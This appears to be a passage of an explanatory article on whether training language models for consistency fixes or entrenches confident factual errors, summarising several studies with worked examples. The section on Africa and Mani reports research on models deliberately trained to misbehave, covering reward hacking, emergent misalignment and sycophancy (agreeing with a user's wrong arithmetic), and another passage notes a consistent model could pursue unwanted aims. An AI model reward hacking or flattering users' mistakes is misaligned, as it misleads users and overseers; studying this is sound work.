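In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The earlier models often avoided questions. Larger and more heavily post-trained models did so far less often, but they gave plausible wrong answers much more often. Their answers were also more stable, though not completely, when the researchers reworded a question.

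A rise in accuracy can hide a rise in false answers. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 40. After training, it gets 45 right and 50 wrong, and declines 5. Its accuracy has risen by half, but its false answers have risen by two-thirds. The models in the Nature study are several generations old, so its rates don't describe current assistants.

A prompt can restore some abstentions, but the model also loses some right answers, and the share lost varies greatly between models. Huang and colleagues told four post-trained models to reply "I do not know" unless they were completely confident, and tested them on equal numbers of confident errors and confident right answers. Qwen3 8B avoided 75% of its errors but lost 35% of its right answers. Mistral 7B avoided only 8% of its errors and lost 3% of its right answers. None of the methods they tried without retraining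 the model removed more than 8.3% of confident errors when tuned to keep at least 97% of the right answers.

### The case for training models to be consistent

The increase in confident errors was a side effect. Some researchers want to train for consistency deliberately, and they disagree about how that would affect correctness.

*Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes the hypothesis "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". A statement either appears in the training text or doesn't, but a model converts that text into probabilities, which makes its knowledge vague and its answers inconsistent. Training for consistency removes the vagueness and strengthens what the model has learned, including its errors. Because developers try to clean the training text so that most of it is right, Liang and colleagues expect right answers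 to gain more than wrong ones, which would raise accuracy.

The argument requires the training text to be mostly right about the particular question, not just on average. The text may be reliable about chemistry and still contain a popular mistake about a chemist's birthplace. It may contain nothing about the chemist's dissertation, in which case making the model more consistent would only make it repeat the same guess. Liang and colleagues accept that such methods struggle when a question needs knowledge from outside the training text, and they suspect that many negative results come from testing on such questions.

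Suppose a model gives the right answer to a "learned" question 70% of the time and one wrong answer the other 30%. On an "unlearned" question, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer 80%. Training then makes it always give the answer it favoured for each question. Following Tan and colleagues, the table counts an error as self-consistent when 15 samples match the wrong greedy answer.

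| 1,000 questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Self-consistent errors before | Self-consistent errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 learned, 400 unlearned | 50% | 60% | 14 | 400 |
| 200 learned, 800 unlearned | 30% | 20% | 28 | 800 |

On the first set, accuracy rises by 10 points, as the hypothesis predicts. But before training, repeated sampling would have exposed nearly all of the wrong answers the model gives most often, and after training it would expose none of them. On the second set, which might represent obscure entities, accuracy falls as well. Training can therefore raise overall accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts, while making the remaining errors much harder to find.

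In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for making consistency an explicit goal of training. Standard objectives score each answer separately, so they can't directly penalise a model for giving different birthplaces in response to two wordings of the same question. They propose adding a function φ that scores a group of questions and answers together. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers have the required relationship and −1 if they don't. For two wordings of the same question, the required relationship is that the answers mean the same thing.

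Training would then maximise

L + λ × (average value of φ),

where L measures performance on ordinary examples or rewards, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. They also describe two alternatives. One treats consistency as a strict condition, and the other pulls the model towards the nearest set of answers that satisfies it.

In the earlier example of Marie Curie's birthplace, the model answers Warsaw six times in ten, Kraków three times and Paris once. Its answers to two wordings of the question would match 46% of the time, for an average φ of −0.54. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, the maximum, whether that answer is Warsaw, Kraków or "I don't know".

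Pres and colleagues recognise that training on φ alone can reward useless answers, such as ones too cautious to ever contradict each other. They suggest either training on φ together with ordinary objectives or adding it later, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. The first option can correct the Kraków model if the ordinary objectives include an example with the right birthplace or a reward that checks facts. A reward for helpful and specific replies might not correct it. The second option could preserve the mistake, because the penalty keeps the model close to an earlier one that already made it.

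Their framework can also link different facts. A model that accepts one statement should reject any that contradict it. This could expose a false birthplace that conflicts with the model's other statements about a person. But changing either statement removes the contradiction, and without a source, consistency doesn't determine which one should change.

Pres and colleagues also note that people may reward an explanation because it sounds convincing, and that a model could behave consistently while pursuing aims its developers don't want. They reply that consistent models should be easier to audit, and they don't argue for perfect consistency. This is a reasonable case for training on consistency alongside other goals, but they rely almost entirely on those other goals to address falsehoods that a model repeats.

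### Evidence that it can strengthen faults

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on models they had first trained to misbehave. They used seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of fault, which gave 108 altered models.

One method samples three answers, keeps the one with the highest average log probability, and trains the model on it. Africa and Mani prove more generally that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it, and rarer if they are less likely to. In the first case, drawing more answers makes the fault even more common.

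The same reasoning applies to the made-up example above, assuming that the answer a model gives more often also has the higher score. On an unlearned question, the right answer is kept only if it appears in all three samples, which happens 0.8% of the time. The model would therefore train on the wrong answer 99.2% of the time, up from the 80% of the time it originally gave that answer. On a learned question, it would train on the right answer 97% of the time, up from 70%.

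In the experiments, training for consistency usually reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The two best methods reduced it in 80% of runs. Consistency training also tended to reduce *emergent misalignment*, a broad pattern of harmful behaviour that develops from training on a narrow task, but it had little overall effect on models' reliance on misleading clues in restaurant reviews.

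*Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistake, usually got worse. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it. Africa and Mani measured it by asking models to check wrong answers to arithmetic problems, such as a claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)

The results suggest that consistency training tends to remove faults that appear only under some conditions and to strengthen those that are stable. A self-consistent factual error is stable, so this training may strengthen it instead of removing it. The evidence for this is indirect because the study didn't test facts about entities. Training on the models' own outputs, without selecting the highest-scoring answers, explained much of the improvement in the less stable faults.

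*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* is weaker evidence against consistency training than its title may suggest. In its tests, a model produces something that should meet a condition, and the same model then judges whether it does. The study combines 12 such tests into a consistency score and compares it with how often models reproduced mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Across 440 pairs of model and medical concept, a consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake, after controlling for accuracy on medical questions.

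The 440 pairs come from only ten models, and the link held only between models. Within models, the estimated effect fell from 1.12 to 0.15, with a standard error of 0.33. Consistency could help someone choose between models, but it didn't identify which concepts a particular model was likely to fail on.

Much of the association also depended on one test, in which the model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. A model that readily approves its own work could score well on some tests of this kind and also overlook a missing safety warning in medical advice. The study excluded named entities and single facts and involved no training for consistency, so it doesn't show whether such training would make a model repeat more false birthplaces.

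### Training that uses both scores

Training can target repeated falsehoods directly if it checks answers against a source. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a six-step method of this kind.

1. Take a passage from the model's training text.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question without showing the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 grade the answers for correctness, using the passage as the reference.
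5. Have it grade whether each answer is informative, meaning that it makes a real attempt at the question.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, write a refusal and train the model to give it.

If a model gave ten identical false dissertation titles, this method would train it to refuse, because the passage contradicts them, whereas a method based on agreement alone would count them as a success. It would do the same for ten different false titles, since "consistently wrong" here doesn't require the answers to match. That is sensible for training, because the model should decline in both cases.

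The method can't test a detail that no selected passage mentions, and if a passage contains a false birthplace, the grader could reject the right one. Llama 3 may also repeat a mistake when grading that it made when answering.

Teaching the missing fact instead of a refusal also has drawbacks. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that as they learned them, they became more likely to give false answers to other questions.

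How developers grade a model also affects whether it learns to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests encourage guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. They propose stating a confidence target in the instructions and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match it, such as nine points for a target of 90%.

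The table shows why this matters for repeated errors. It compares the reward for three possible replies under different rules, assuming that the model currently gives the same false title in all its other samples.

| Rule | Same false title | Abstention | True title |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for matching the other samples | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One point if right, otherwise none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One point if right, minus nine if wrong | −9 | 0 | 1 |

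The first rule strengthens the error. The second would reward the true title, but if the model never produces it, every reply scores zero and training doesn't push the model towards abstaining. The third favours abstaining over the false title even if the model never produces the true one, as long as it sometimes abstains during training.

Pres and colleagues describe a related idea, in which the model estimates its chance of answering a question correctly before answering. Training compares this estimate with the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. If ten sampled answers all give the same false title, that share is zero, and the model should learn to state a confidence close to zero. They note that this requires an outside source of correct answers, unlike most of their other consistency goals.

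Both approaches still have to work on questions that training didn't include. A model may learn to decline a question about one person's dissertation but still invent titles for other people's. When Cheang and colleagues tried to teach Llama to refuse, it declined only a third of new questions in the association-driven group. An evaluator should therefore test refusal training on new entities, and also on questions the model previously answered correctly, to see how many of those it now declines.
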